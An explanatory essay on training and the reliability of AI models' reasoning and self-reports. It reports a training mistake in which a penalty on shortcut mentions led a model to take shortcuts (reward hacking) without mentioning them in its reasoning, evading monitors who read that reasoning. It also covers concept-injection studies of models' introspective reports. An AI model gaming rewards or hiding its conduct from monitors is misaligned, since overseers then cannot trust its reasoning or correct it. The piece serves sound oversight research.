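Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training mistake. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers read it for signs of shortcuts, which are ways to score well without doing the task as intended. In one training run, a penalty for shortcuts was mistakenly applied to this reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

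Written reasoning isn't quite a self-report, since the model also uses it to do the task, but researchers rely on it in much the same way. A simple calculation shows how a penalty like this affects what they can conclude. Suppose a model takes shortcuts on 30% of tasks, mentions 90% of those shortcuts, and never mentions one it didn't take. If its reasoning mentions no shortcut, the probability that it took one is

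(0.3 × 0.1) / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7) ≈ 0.04

If training reduces the share it mentions to 60%, the probability rises to

(0.3 × 0.4) / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7) ≈ 0.15

The reasoning looks equally innocent in both cases. A researcher who didn't know about the penalty might see fewer openly discussed shortcuts and conclude that the model had improved.

Training can also affect whether models say they have inner states. Macar and colleagues suspected that models learn to deny having thoughts as part of learning to refuse certain requests. When they removed the direction in Gemma's activations that is responsible for refusals, the model detected 64% of injections, up from 11%, and its false alarm rate rose from 0% to 7%. So some of its earlier denials were false, probably because of training.

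But models' reports are not more reliable without this training. Before any of it, Gemma reported an injected thought on about 40% of trials whether or not there had been one, so its reports didn't indicate whether a thought had been injected. In OLMo-3.1-32B, false alarms fell to nearly zero only after training on pairs of better and worse answers. Training it to imitate good answers didn't have this effect.

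The value of a model's report as evidence depends on whether training ties the report to the state it describes. Researchers who inject a concept into a model know that it is there, so they can reward the model for reporting an injection only when one has occurred. Macar and colleagues used a similar approach to train a small adjustment to Gemma, which raised its detection rate for concepts it hadn't trained on by 75 percentage points without increasing false alarms. Nobody can yet do the same for beliefs in general, because that would require knowing what the model believes before asking it. Until someone can, a model's statement that it has no beliefs is very weak evidence if its developers trained it to say so, and so is "I believe that P" if they trained it to sound like a person.
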